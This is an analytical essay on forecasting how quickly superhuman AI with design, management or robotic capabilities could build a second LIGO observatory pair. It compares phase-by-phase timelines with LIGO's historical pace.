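An AI that controlled robots and factories could expand industry itself. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that once machines replace human manual labor, robots and the factories that make them could double in number about once a year with current physical technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from data on American industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a range from a few months to a few years and predicts a gradual start, because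 people would have to help build the first capable robots.

If an economy can copy its factories in a year, as these forecasts suggest, a typical factory cannot take much more than a year to build and equip. The buildings and vacuum tubes at LIGO's Hanford site, which took more than three years, could presumably go up much faster too. Whether the mirrors and suspensions could also be made faster is less clear. An expanding economy has to make steel, motors and chips in enormous quantities, but its growth doesn't require practice at making parts that only one observatory needs.

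### Epoch AI's method

Estimates of how soon superhuman AI could build specific technologies are rare. Epoch AI quotes a prediction by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that a fast-growing population of superhuman AIs would have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft near the speed of light within a year or two. Such predictions assume that AI will improve very quickly and that enough capable AIs could then build almost anything within a couple of years. Epoch AI considers the first assumption plausible, but people have hardly examined the second. Economic growth is a poor substitute for such estimates, because a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether anyone had built a particular machine. Biological growth rates, such as those of fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, are also little help in estimating how long a particular machine would take to build.

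Epoch AI therefore wants estimates for one concretely defined technology at a time, with stated assumptions about how many copies of the AI there are, how fast they work and what machines they control. It knows of only one public example, Binder's analysis of a solar power system that robots could build and that might double in size within weeks.

Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain for such work with two examples. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could take rockets into space, 41 years before one got there, and Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful forecasts and that failed ones might look much worse.

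Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests first estimating what a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could do. If they could build something within a few years, smarter AIs could too. Otherwise, the estimate at least shows which abilities or resources they lacked.

### A second LIGO

The method can be tried on a second LIGO, a new pair of observatories with 4-kilometer arms that are as sensitive as Advanced LIGO was at its first detection. The builders start with the complete design but no sites, buildings or parts. Building this pair is easier than building a frontier instrument because all the technology already works.

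The AI consists of as many copies as the project can use, each at least as good as the best human experts and a thousand times as fast. It comes in three versions. The first only does design work, including writing assembly procedures and fault-finding software. The second also manages the project, which is already funded. The third and most powerful also controls robots and factories.

LIGO's own dates provide the starting point. They include 4.6 years from the construction proposal to groundbreaking, 3.6 years until Hanford's last vacuum tube was in place, 3.6 years to install the advanced detector at Livingston and lock it, and 1.3 years from then to the first detection. The times in the other columns are assumptions:

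| Phase | LIGO's pace (years) | AI that only designs | AI that also manages, with ample money | AI that also commands robots and factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, funding and sites | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Buildings and vacuum tubes | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Installation | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Commissioning | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Total | 13.1 | 12.1 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Speed-up | – | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

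Once funded, the project still needs a year for land and permits. Good management halves the building and installation times by adding crews and shifts, and robots shorten them to six months each. All totals assume that a detectable wave arrives as promptly as it did in 2015.

Management and money make a much larger difference than design. More than half of the extra time saved by the managing version over the design-only version comes from not waiting for approval and funding, so an AI that had to wait for a government to decide would lose most of that gain.

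The result is also sensitive to the assumption that land and permits take one year. That seems optimistic, because officials were still discussing restrictions around LIGO-India's site ten years after the agreement to build it. If land and permits took three years, the speed-ups would fall to 1.8 for the managing AI and 2.9 for the AI with robots.

Mirror production could also become the slowest step. LIGO took two years to turn raw glass into its first fully measured mirror at Hanford. In the robot version, the buildings are ready after a year and a half, so mirrors made at the old pace would delay installation by six months. To avoid this delay, the AI would have to speed up the polishing and coating, or order the glass before it had permission to build.

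A frontier version would also need new technology. The demonstrations for Advanced LIGO took about seven years, from 1998 to 2005, and adding them would bring the total at LIGO's pace to 20.1 years. In the better-management case, halving those seven years would give a total of 8.8 years, a speed-up of 2.3. In the robot case, cutting them to two would give a total of 4.5 years, a speed-up of 4.5. Two years would allow four rounds of prototypes if each took six months, a quarter of the time that CERN's dipoles needed.
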